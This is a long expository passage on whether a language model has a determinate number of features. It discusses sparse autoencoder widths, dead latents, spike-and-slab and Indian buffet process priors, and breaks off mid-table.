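# Is there a fact about how many features a language model represents?

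## Features, dictionaries and what a true count would require

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Later layers use these activations to predict what comes next. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, an activation passed between layers has 4,096 entries.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors carry. Single neurons, the individual entries of a vector, turned out to be poor units for this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for units called features, which need not coincide with neurons. A feature is a hypothesised unit of what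 the model itself represents, for example that a passage is in French or that it mentions a dog. The main search tool returns a list of candidate features, and the analyst sets the length of the list in advance. Published lists for a single layer run from 512 entries to more than 33 million. It is an open question whether the model itself has a definite number of features, independent of the analyst's choice.

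### Directions and superposition

Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state it as an equation. For a text t, the activation is

x(t) = z₁(t)·a₁ + z₂(t)·a₂ + … + zₘ(t)·aₘ

where zᵢ(t) is the value of feature i on that text and aᵢ is a fixed vector. "Linear" covers two properties, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) spells out: the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and scaling a feature scales its vector. The same paper suggests that directions encoding a coordinate or some other numerical value may be exceptions.

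The equation alone does not determine m. Any vector is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the direction of one neuron, so the equation holds trivially if the features are the neurons and m is the number of neurons. The hypothesis is not trivial because it also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the zᵢ are nonzero on any one text.

Sparsity would also let a model represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one neuron carries two independent features, each present on a small fraction p of inputs. The neuron takes the value +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and a later layer distinguishes them by sign. The scheme fails only when both features occur together and cancel, which happens with probability p².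 If each feature occurs on one input in a hundred, it fails on one in ten thousand.

Geometry sets a very high ceiling on superposition. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more fit if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the standard argument. If m vectors are drawn at random with entries of ±1/√d, the chance that some pair has an inner product larger than μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2), so a suitable set must exist whenever m is below exp(dμ²/4). With μ = 0.2, which keeps every pair within 12 degrees of a right angle, the formula guarantees about 780 million directions in 2,048 dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee for 4,096 dimensions drops to about 28,000. The ceiling therefore depends steeply on how much overlap one tolerates, and at μ = 0.2 it excludes none of the published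 list lengths.

A layer may also have room for more directions than readable features. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Each is easy to read when it occurs alone, but all three at equal strength add up to zero, which is also the activation when no feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions a layer needs depends on the decoder. If up to k of m features may be active at once and one fixed linear map must recover them all within a set error, that number grows roughly as k² log m. A non-linear decoder can work with about k log(m/k). These results cover only what a layer could hold, so researchers fit dictionaries to learn what a trained model does hold.

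### From dictionary to sparse autoencoder

A dictionary is a set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activations. In symbols,

x = Dz + ε

Here x is an activation with d entries, and D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is a direction, called an atom. The vector z has m entries, which give the strength of each atom on this input, and nearly all of them are zero. The term ε is the unexplained remainder. The analyst observes only x. When m exceeds d, there are generally infinitely many ways to write x as a combination of the atoms, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them down.

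The usual tool for finding D is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units:

z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder, on the upper line, computes the strengths, and the function σ sets weak or negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies the strengths by the columns of W_dec, which serve as the dictionary, and adds a constant vector. Each of the m units is a latent, a candidate for a feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

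‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. S(z) grows as more latents become active or as their strengths increase, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the number of active latents directly. Another common design keeps the k largest strengths on each activation and zeroes the rest, so the analyst sets the sparsity by choosing k. All these losses depend only on the activations, so, as Bricken and colleagues note, training does not take into account a direction's effect on the model's output, although McDougall and colleagues afterwards adjust a few of their autoencoders with a loss that does.

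The width of an autoencoder, m, is the number of its latents. It is the size of a matrix, so researchers must choose it before training. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. A dead latent is one that never fires on a large test sample. Many papers call latents features, but McDougall and colleagues distinguish the two terms, which matters a good deal for counting features.

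### Widths in use, and three different numbers

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mention their use in studying safety-relevant behaviour, including for the system card, or safety report, of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers choose dictionary widths by convention and budget. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with activations of 2,048 to 5,120 entries. For ordinary models, the width is always 16 times the length of the activation. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, the team also trained dictionaries at 64 times that length to capture finer detail. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose two widths for a small Qwen3 model. McDougall and colleagues offer four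 widths for selected layers of every Gemma 3 model they cover, so users must choose among them. The download page for one of the models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64k or 256k.

The largest widths in this group come from older work. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models.

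| Source | Language model | Widths for the same layer | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | under 300 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50 or 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32K, 128K | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 16K, 65K | 80 or 160 |

For each computing budget, Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination of dictionary width and training time that gave the lowest loss. The best width rose with the budget, approximately as a power law. It therefore depends on how much computation the analyst uses, and over the range tested it did not level off at any number that one might attribute to Claude.

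They also counted dead latents, on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest autoencoder's latents never fired, compared with 35% for the middle one and 65% for the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the live count rises with width, but much more slowly. It also depends on the sample and the training method as well as the model. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens will usually look dead on 10 million. The *Qwen-Scope* team added a term to the loss that keeps latents in use, and almost none of theirs are dead, so the live count for those dictionaries nearly equals the width.

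Talk of "34 million features" therefore conflates three numbers. The first is the autoencoder's width, which the analysts set at 34 million. The second is the number of its latents that fired on the sample of text, about 12 million. The third is the number of features that Claude 3 Sonnet had at that layer. Templeton and colleagues do not claim to have found this number, and they describe their set of features as incomplete.

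### What would make the count a fact

There is a fact about how many features a model represents if the model, a stated layer and a stated set of inputs together fix one number, and if that number stays the same when the analyst changes the autoencoder's width, sparsity penalty or random seed (which sets its starting weights). The inputs matter because a dictionary can only describe activations that some text produces. For example, a model trained on chemistry may produce no chemistry-related activations on a corpus of cookery.

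Agreement between analysts is not enough to meet this condition. Two teams that both set the width at 16 times the activation length, and both avoid dead latents, will report the same number whatever the model contains. Disagreement does not show that no true count exists, since a poor method can miss one that does. There is also no agreed measure for telling good dictionaries from poor ones, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. Low reconstruction error cannot serve as that measure, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

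A stricter standard concerns the list and not just its length. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it has three properties:

- It is unique, so that no variant of the list would do instead.
- It is complete, so that it includes every necessary feature.
- It is atomic, so that no unit on it divides into smaller ones.

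Each property prevents a different miscount. An incomplete list gives at best a lower bound. A list that includes compounds may count the same ingredients many times. If the list is not unique, another valid list may have a different length.

Canonical units would give a determinate count, but the count could be determinate without them. In linear algebra, for example, a space of d dimensions has infinitely many bases (minimal sets of vectors from which one can build every other vector in the space). No basis is privileged, but every basis has exactly d members. Features might likewise have a fixed number even if no single list of them is the correct one. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their experiments with dictionaries of different sizes lead them to doubt that sparse autoencoders find such units, and they call the choice of dictionary size subjective.

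### Three colours and three shapes

A toy network that represents coloured shapes illustrates the difficulty of counting features. Its nine possible inputs combine a colour (red, green or blue) with a shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes every input with two active atoms, so a blue square is blue plus square. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one active atom per input.

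Suppose the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square vectors. Both dictionaries then reconstruct all nine activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. If the penalty counts active atoms, it is 2 per activation for the six-atom dictionary and 1 for the nine-atom dictionary. An L1 penalty is 2 for the first and about 1.41 for the second, because a single atom of length one needs strength √2 to reach the sum. The nine-atom dictionary therefore has the lower loss at any positive λ, but an analyst who allows only six latents will not find it.

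The smaller dictionary is more economical. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 20 atoms, while the dictionary of combinations would need 100. If blue triangles never occurred, the dictionary of combinations would need only eight atoms instead of nine, but the smaller one would still need six. The original nine activations span five dimensions regardless of the dictionary's width, penalty or seed, but five is neither the number of colours and shapes nor the number of their combinations.

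Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features exist beyond any single model. Three kinds of answer are possible for the count.

There may be a fact about how many features a model represents. The toy network, for example, might have six because the network itself handles colour separately from shape, and a dictionary of nine features would then be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions on the data, only one dictionary fits. On this view, differences between published dictionaries are measurement errors.

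The number of features may instead depend on the analyst's stated choices. The count would be six if two atoms can be active at once and nine if only one can, and both counts would be correct. A full answer would then give the permitted error, the sparsity and the inputs along with the count, and two analysts who made the same choices would have to get the same count.

There may instead be no true count. Dictionaries of different sizes could remain equally good even after the analyst has stated every choice, or what the model represents might not come in separate units, as when a quantity such as position varies continuously.

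## Spike-and-slab models: dictionary learning as probabilistic inference

A standard way to infer an unknown number is to write down a model of how the data arose, treat the number as one of the model's unknowns, and calculate how probable each value is given the data. Applied to a language model's activations, this would give a probability for each possible number of features. The simplest version fixes the number of atoms and infers everything else. This section starts there because ordinary sparse autoencoders approximate the same calculation but leave out the part that could compare one width with another.

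### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each possible explanation before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each explanation. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the data.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, illustrate this with two possible causes of a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to a wetness reading on the lawn and 3 to one on the roof. A sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn reading and nothing to the roof reading. Each cause independently has a prior probability of 0.1, and both readings have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.05. The table gives the posterior for a lawn reading of 2 and a roof reading of either 1.5, which is halfway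 between dry and wet, or 3.

| Explanation | Prior | Posterior, roof at 1.5 | Posterior, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.421 | 0.023 |
| Rain only | 0.09 | 0.287 | 0.944 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.09 | 0.287 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

When the roof reading is 1.5, rain and the sprinkler each have a total probability of 0.29. When it is 3, rain rises to 0.96 and the sprinkler falls to 0.03, even though sprinklers do not wet roofs and the lawn reading is unchanged. The sprinkler becomes less likely because rain probably accounts for the wet lawn, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

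The example is a small dictionary problem. The two readings form an activation with two entries, and the two causes are the atoms (2, 3) and (2, 0). These atoms overlap because both contribute to the first entry.

### The model and its inference

The spike-and-slab model extends this to m atoms whose strengths vary. It describes each activation x as follows:

sᵢ = 1 with probability π, and 0 otherwise

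wᵢ comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance τ²

zᵢ = sᵢ·wᵢ

x = Dz + ε, where each entry of ε is Gaussian with variance σ²

The switch sᵢ determines whether atom i is present, and wᵢ determines its strength if it is. The "spike" is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the "slab" is the continuous spread of strengths. In *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012) compare the atoms to piano keys. A pianist presses only a few keys at any moment, and each may sound soft or loud.

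For a known dictionary, inference on one activation has four steps.

1. Take one pattern of switches, for example atoms 3 and 40 on and all the others off. A pattern with k atoms on has prior probability πᵏ(1 − π)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.
2. Calculate how well the pattern fits x, averaging over all possible sizes. Because the slab and the noise are both Gaussian, this average has an exact formula: x is Gaussian, its mean is μ times the sum of the active atoms, and its covariance is σ²I + τ²·Dₛ·Dₛᵀ, where Dₛ contains only the active atoms.
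3. Multiply the results of the first two steps, do the same for every other pattern, and divide each product by the total.
4. For each pattern, calculate the likely sizes of the active atoms, which again follow a Gaussian.

The difficulty is that m atoms have 2ᵐ possible patterns. Twenty atoms have about a million. For 16,384 atoms, a common width for a small sparse autoencoder, the number has 4,933 digits. The posterior also tends to have many separate peaks, as Sheikh and colleagues point out, so a single bell-shaped approximation fits it badly.

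Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior. Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2012), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, draw random samples from it, deciding first whether each switch is on and then how large the coefficient is. Sheikh and colleagues keep only the switch patterns that carry most of the probability. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, give every atom its own probability and expected size, as if the atoms were independent once x is known. Their algorithm starts with the values from the prior. For each atom, it subtracts from x what the other atoms probably contribute, compares the remainder with the atom, and moves the atom's probability and size part of the way towards the values that fit best. It repeats this perhaps 20 times. If two atoms are similar, both may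 start out partly on. The one that fits better then accounts for more of x, which leaves less evidence for the other. This effect, called explaining away, makes the result sparser with each pass.

Sheikh and colleagues warn that treating the atoms as independent can bias the dictionary towards perpendicular atoms, and their own method separated mixed signals more accurately. On image denoising, the independent approximation stopped improving as the number of atoms grew. Such a plateau can come from the approximation itself, so it is weak evidence that the data contain no more features to find.

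The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes each latent in one pass, without repeated subtraction, usually from a single weighted sum of the entries of x. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such encoder can give the exact posterior probability of an atom that partly overlaps another. In the lawn example with the roof at 1.5, the best such encoder gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.14, while the exact answer is 0.29. The proof covers most of the usual designs, but not those that keep the k largest strengths on each activation, because in those designs every latent's output depends on all the others.

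Learning the dictionary adds an outer loop. The analyst uses the current posterior to refit D, by regressing the activations on the expected strengths, and resets each atom's prior probability of being on to its average posterior probability. Inference then runs again with the new dictionary. This procedure estimates the directions, sizes, probabilities and noise level from the data, but not m. The next section covers priors that don't fix m in advance.

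### Sparse autoencoders as point estimates

The logarithm of the posterior connects this model to the losses of the previous section. For a given dictionary,

−ln p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) − ln p(z) + constant

The z that minimises this expression is the most probable set of strengths, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The expression's first term is the reconstruction error and its second is a sparsity penalty. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret the training objective of sparse autoencoders this way, following earlier work on sparse coding in neuroscience. The encoder is a further shortcut, since it only approximates the minimising z.

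Each penalty corresponds to a prior. The L1 penalty matches a Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−b|z|), so −ln p(z) is b|z| plus a constant. Multiplying the negative log posterior by 2σ² gives the familiar loss with λ = 2σ²b. Goodfellow and colleagues object to this prior on two grounds. First, a draw from it is zero with probability zero, so the model does not really describe absent features, and zeros appear only because the analyst reports the most probable value. Second, the single parameter b controls both how rare features are and how large they are. For one isolated atom of length one and true strength c, the L1 estimate is c − λ/2, so a larger penalty gives fewer active latents but also understates the strength of those that remain active.

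In the spike-and-slab model, a switch contributes ln(1 − π) to the log probability when it is off and ln π when it is on. Turning one latent on therefore costs

ln((1 − π)/π)

At π = 0.001 this is 6.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of log probability for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Considering this penalty alone, the latent must reduce the squared error by more than 13.8σ² to be worth including. If the slab is broad, the sizes add a further penalty that is nearly the same for every active latent. The total is then a fixed penalty per active latent, like the L0 penalty in Gemma Scope 2. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that when such a penalty becomes very small, minimizing the loss means reconstructing the data perfectly with the fewest active latents, which the paper calls infeasible. Keeping at most k latents corresponds to a prior that assigns zero probability to every pattern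 with more than k active latents.

So the choice of λ includes a guess about how noisy the activations are and how rare the features are. But *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the L1 loss from a different model, in which an activation is the sum of many small contributions from topics. A good fit therefore cannot show which of the two models is right.

The priors also assume that features are independent, so the presence of one carries no information about any other. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that this assumption follows from using a penalty summed over latents, which corresponds to a prior that is a product over them. Lubana and colleagues find the same assumption across tokens and show that activations violate it. In two language models, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation.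 The number of dimensions in which activations vary also rose over the course of the text, whereas the prior assumes the same sparsity at every position. The statistical model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches how the data arose.

Replacing the posterior with a single estimate also loses information. With the roof at 1.5, the most probable explanation in the table is "neither", at 0.421. The point estimate would be that no cause is active, although the probability that at least one is active is 0.579. Dictionary learning can lose information in the same way, because training returns one dictionary without showing whether others were nearly as probable.

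A point estimate also cannot compare widths fairly, which is a more serious loss for counting features. A wider dictionary can always reproduce the best solution of a narrower one by leaving its extra atoms unused, so the best attainable training loss never gets worse as the width m grows. A full Bayesian comparison averages the probability of the data over all dictionaries of a given width, weighted by their prior. Additional atoms lower this average unless they improve the fit enough to compensate, because they spread the prior over many dictionaries that fit badly. Mohamed and colleagues also found that averaging helped in practice. Their spike-and-slab models predicted unseen data better than L1 minimisation on a range of data sets, even with limited computing time.

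### Two versions for language models

Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, applies part of this approach to language-model activations. It keeps the switches and the Gaussian noise but drops the slab, so an active atom always has the same size. If a feature occurs at two strengths, BeFOND must either use more than one atom for it or treat the difference as noise. For each activation, the algorithm starts from the prior probability that each atom is active and updates these probabilities over several steps, without an encoder. At each step, it reduces the evidence for each atom by what overlapping atoms already account for. The remaining evidence must exceed the penalty of ln((1 − π)/π), multiplied by a setting that controls the weight of the prior.

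After each step, BeFOND uses its latest probabilities as the new prior and applies the same activation again. This counts the same evidence several times, so the final probabilities are not a proper posterior. BeFOND also learns only one dictionary, at a width the analyst chooses.

BeFOND's second change concerns rare features. In ordinary training, the average update to an atom is proportional to how often the atom is active, so an atom for something that occurs once in 10,000 tokens learns a thousand times more slowly than one for something that occurs once in ten. BeFOND rescales the updates to remove most of this difference. It was tested on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, using dictionaries of the same width. On average, fewer than one of BeFOND's latents was dead. With the original training recipes, about 1,700 latents were dead in BatchTopK, which keeps the largest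 strengths across a batch, and about 8,100 in JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. An analyst counting live latents would have reported about 14,700 and 8,300 features for the same data. Better recipes cut the dead latents to 504 and 367, so much of the shortfall came from training. Because BeFOND was given the correct width, its near-perfect count is not an estimate of the number of features either.

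Nobody knows the right width for real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. The team trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms on 50 million tokens and scored them in two ways. The first is how accurately a single latent detects a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. The second, RAVEL, measures whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity without affecting the others.

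| Method | Detection, 16k | Detection, 524k | RAVEL, 16k | RAVEL, 524k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.761 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.685 |

Matryoshka BatchTopK trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Mean-field inference is a probabilistic method that also updates its answer repeatedly but learns the dictionary with a standard optimiser. Its performance got slightly worse from one end of the range to the other, so a probabilistic model alone does not explain BeFOND's gains.

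BeFOND's scores for Gemma-2-2B were still rising at a width of 524,288. This makes it doubtful that widening the dictionary beyond the smaller sizes reveals little more, as the BatchTopK results might suggest. The scores do not establish that the model has at least 524,288 features. The gain in detection is 1.8 percentage points, and it shrinks to half a point with five latents per concept instead of one. The largest dictionary also used a different prior weight and step size from the others, so width is not the only thing that changed. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK over the part of training that was timed.

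Variational sparse autoencoders instead replace each latent's single value with a Gaussian distribution and draw a random sample from it during training. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) describe the hope that this noise would limit how much information each latent can carry and so push the dictionary towards general features. Analysts could then control the level of detail more directly than by changing the dictionary's width. Baker and Li tested this on a small one-layer language model, using a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time, and trained each main configuration 13 times.

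Public implementations fix the variance and in practice never sample. The probabilistic term in the loss then reduces to half the sum of the squared strengths, so the method is an ordinary top-k autoencoder with an extra penalty. Once Baker and Li had matched five details of the code, the two methods were indistinguishable. With sampling switched on, the variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 90% to about 33%. Sampling added noise before the step that picks the 256 largest latents, and this noise was at least 80 times larger than the typical gap between the smallest latent picked and the largest one left out. Two passes over the same token therefore picked almost unrelated sets, with an overlap of 0.109, where identical sets score 1 and chance gives 0.067.

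The Gaussian prior contributed little to this failure. Removing its term from the training loss recovered only 3.9% of the lost reconstruction, and the sampling itself caused the rest. Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior as a possible next step but did not test one. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one, but to recover signals from indirect measurements. It describes two difficulties that would also apply here. Someone has to choose the prior probability that a latent is on, and gradients do not pass easily through a random on/off choice.

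### Description length as a guide to width

There is a cheaper way to compare widths. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down in an efficient code, so a more probable description is also a shorter one. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. To transmit an activation, one has to name each active latent, which takes log₂ m bits, and give its strength, which takes some fixed number of bits B. The total is at most about

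L0 × (log₂ m + B)

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction error, but naming each one takes more bits (14 at a width of 16,384 and 20 at 1,048,576). At one extreme, the analyst uses the neurons themselves, and a GPT-2 activation, with 768 entries at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, every possible text has its own latent. Only one latent is active at a time, but naming it takes as many bits as writing out the text. A sparse autoencoder between these extremes needed 1,405 bits per token. On images of handwritten digits, the paper compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and looked for the sparsity that gave the shortest description.

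Unlike the training loss, this gives a reason to prefer one width over another. The preferred width still depends on the permitted error, the precision of the strengths and the code. The code matters most for the count because choosing an efficient code is equivalent to choosing a prior.

### Six atoms or nine

The coloured shapes of the previous section show how much the prior can decide. The calculation is an illustration and does not describe a trained model. Assume that all nine inputs are equally common, that an active atom always has the same size, and that there is too little noise to confuse one input with another. Both dictionaries then rebuild every activation equally well, so the comparison depends on the cost of the switches. A switch that is on with probability π costs on average

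H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π) bits

In the six-atom dictionary, each colour and each shape is on for a third of the inputs. In the nine-atom dictionary, each combination is on for a ninth. Per input, the costs are

6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits

9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits

Encoding one of nine equally likely inputs should take only log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Both dictionaries use more because independent switches allow patterns that never occur, such as a shape with two colours or none. The nine patterns that do occur receive only 20% of the prior probability with six atoms and 39% with nine.

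The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard approximation to the full Bayesian comparison, also adds a penalty of ½ ln n nats for every fitted number, where n is the number of inputs. With activations of 768 entries, the three extra atoms contain 2,304 numbers, so their penalty is 1,152 ln n nats. The nine-atom dictionary uses 0.98 fewer bits, or 0.68 fewer nats, on each input. The criterion therefore favours six atoms up to about 16,500 inputs and nine beyond that, by a margin that grows with more data. BeFOND's 50 million training tokens are about 3,000 times that number.

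With more data, a Bayesian analyst therefore becomes confident that there are nine atoms, although the inputs came from three colours and three shapes. The calculation is correct, but neither model matches how the inputs arose, and the dictionary of combinations happens to fit the faulty prior better. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so finding them split is poor evidence that a network does not encode them. A prior that picks exactly one colour and one shape would remove the problem here. Both dictionaries would then need 3.17 bits per input, and the analyst would favour the six-atom dictionary because it has fewer numbers to fit. But the analyst would have to know in advance which atoms are colours and which are shapes.

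The data can also settle the matter with the independent switches left in place. Suppose that colour and shape vary in strength independently, so that one blue square is 1.2 times blue plus 0.9 times square and the next has other proportions. Each combination, previously a single point that one atom could reach, now fills part of a plane, which takes two atoms to describe. Each colour direction lies in three of the nine planes, one for each shape, and each shape direction lies in three, one for each colour. Any other direction lies in at most one. Nine planes with two atoms each make 18 places to fill, and an atom can fill at most three of them, so at least six atoms are necessary. Only the three colour and three shape directions do it with six.

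The nine combination atoms cannot describe these activations even when several are active. Each contains colour and shape in equal amounts, so in any mixture of them the total colour strength equals the total shape strength. A blue square with 1.2 of blue and 0.9 of square doesn't fit this pattern, and the nine-atom model has to treat the mismatch as noise. If the strengths vary with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, both small compared with the strengths themselves, the nine-atom model incurs an additional penalty of ½[r − ln(1 + r)] nats per input, where r = τ²/σ². This penalty exceeds the model's advantage of 0.68 nats once τ is more than about 1.6 times σ. With τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the penalty is 9.5 bits per input and the advantage is 0.98 bits, so the six-atom model scores better at any sample size.

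This works only if colour and shape vary in strength independently. If they always grew stronger or weaker together, the examples of each combination would lie along a line, so one atom would still be enough for each combination and the nine-atom dictionary would keep its advantage. The uniqueness theorems discussed later make this requirement for sufficiently varied data precise.

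## The Indian buffet process: leaving the number of features open

The spike-and-slab model infers almost everything about a dictionary except its width. In 2005, Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced the Indian buffet process (IBP), a prior that leaves the width open. It is a probability distribution over tables of switches, with one row per observation and an unlimited number of columns, one per feature. Combined with data, it gives a posterior over the number of columns in use, which looks like a direct answer to how many features there are.

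### From K atoms to an unlimited number

The process is the limit of an ordinary model with K atoms, and *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) introduces it this way. In the version that Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, sets out, each atom k has its own probability πₖ of being on:

πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

zₙₖ = 1 with probability πₖ, and 0 otherwise

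The Beta distribution is a standard prior for an unknown probability. Its mean here is α/(K + α), so the expected number of atoms active on one observation is Kα/(K + α). As K grows, each atom is active less often, and this expected number approaches α.

The next step averages over the unknown πₖ. If mₖ of the first n − 1 observations have atom k, then observation n has it with probability

(mₖ + α/K) / (n + α/K)

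As K goes to infinity, the α/K terms vanish for an atom that some earlier observation has, so observation n has that atom with probability mₖ/n. Each atom that hasn't appeared before has a probability close to α/(Kn), but there are nearly K of them, so together they add α/n new features on average. The number of successes among very many rare, independent events follows a Poisson distribution, so observation n adds a Poisson(α/n) number of new features.

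The name comes from describing this rule as customers walking one by one along a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The customers are observations and the dishes are features. The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes. Customer n takes each previously tried dish k with probability mₖ/n, where mₖ is the number of earlier customers who took it, so popular dishes become more popular. Customer n then tries a Poisson(α/n) number of new dishes.

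With α = 20, the first token has about 20 features. The second has each of those with probability one half, plus about 10 new ones. The hundredth token adds 0.2 new features on average, and the millionth adds 0.00002. Every token has 20 features on average, because later tokens have more features that already appeared in earlier ones.

The order of the customers does not affect the probability of the final table if we ignore the labels on the columns. This property, called exchangeability, lets an algorithm treat any observation as if it had arrived last.

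### The beta process and the coefficients

The derivation averaged over the probabilities πₖ, but one can also keep them. A beta process is a random collection of infinitely many atoms, each with a direction and a probability of use. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (2011) credits Thibaux and Jordan with showing that averaging over these probabilities gives the Indian buffet process.

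In the simplest beta process, the expected number of atoms with a probability of use between a and b is α·ln(b/a). With α = 20, about 46 atoms are expected to be active on more than a tenth of observations, another 46 on between a hundredth and a tenth, and another 46 in each further tenfold band. There are infinitely many bands, so there are infinitely many atoms, although their probabilities add up to 20 on average.

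The Indian buffet process therefore has no finite total number of features to infer. An analyst can infer only the number that have appeared in a given sample, which is always finite. That number depends on how much text the analyst has run through the language model, so it is not a property of the language model alone.

Attaching a direction to each column and a strength to each active switch turns the table of switches into a dictionary model. Knowles and Ghahramani did this for factor analysis in 2011. Zhang describes the result as the spike-and-slab model with an unlimited number of atoms. The penalty for switching an atom on now depends on how many other observations have it. The penalty is 2.2 nats if a tenth of them do and 13.8 nats if one in a million does.

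### How fast the count grows

Adding up α/n over N observations gives the expected number of features in use. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) states the full distribution, which is Poisson with mean

α·H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

H_N is the N-th harmonic number, approximately ln N + 0.577. For a billion tokens, H_N is 21.3, so with α = 20 the expected number of features is 426, with a standard deviation of only about 21.

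Logarithmic growth is slow, and Teh and Görür introduced a version with three parameters that can grow much faster. Battiston and Luo (2025), in *An Infinite BART Model*, give its rule. Observation n has an existing feature with probability (mₖ − σ)/(n − 1 + c), and the average number of new features it adds is

α · Γ(1 + c)·Γ(n − 1 + c + σ) / [Γ(n + c)·Γ(c + σ)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Setting c = 1 and σ = 0 recovers the ordinary buffet. A positive σ makes reuse less likely, most noticeably for rare features, and leaves more room for new ones. With c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the sum over N observations comes to approximately

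α·(4·√(N/π) − 2)

so the count grows with the square root of the amount of data. The table gives both expectations for α = 20.

| Tokens | Ordinary buffet | Three parameters, c = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
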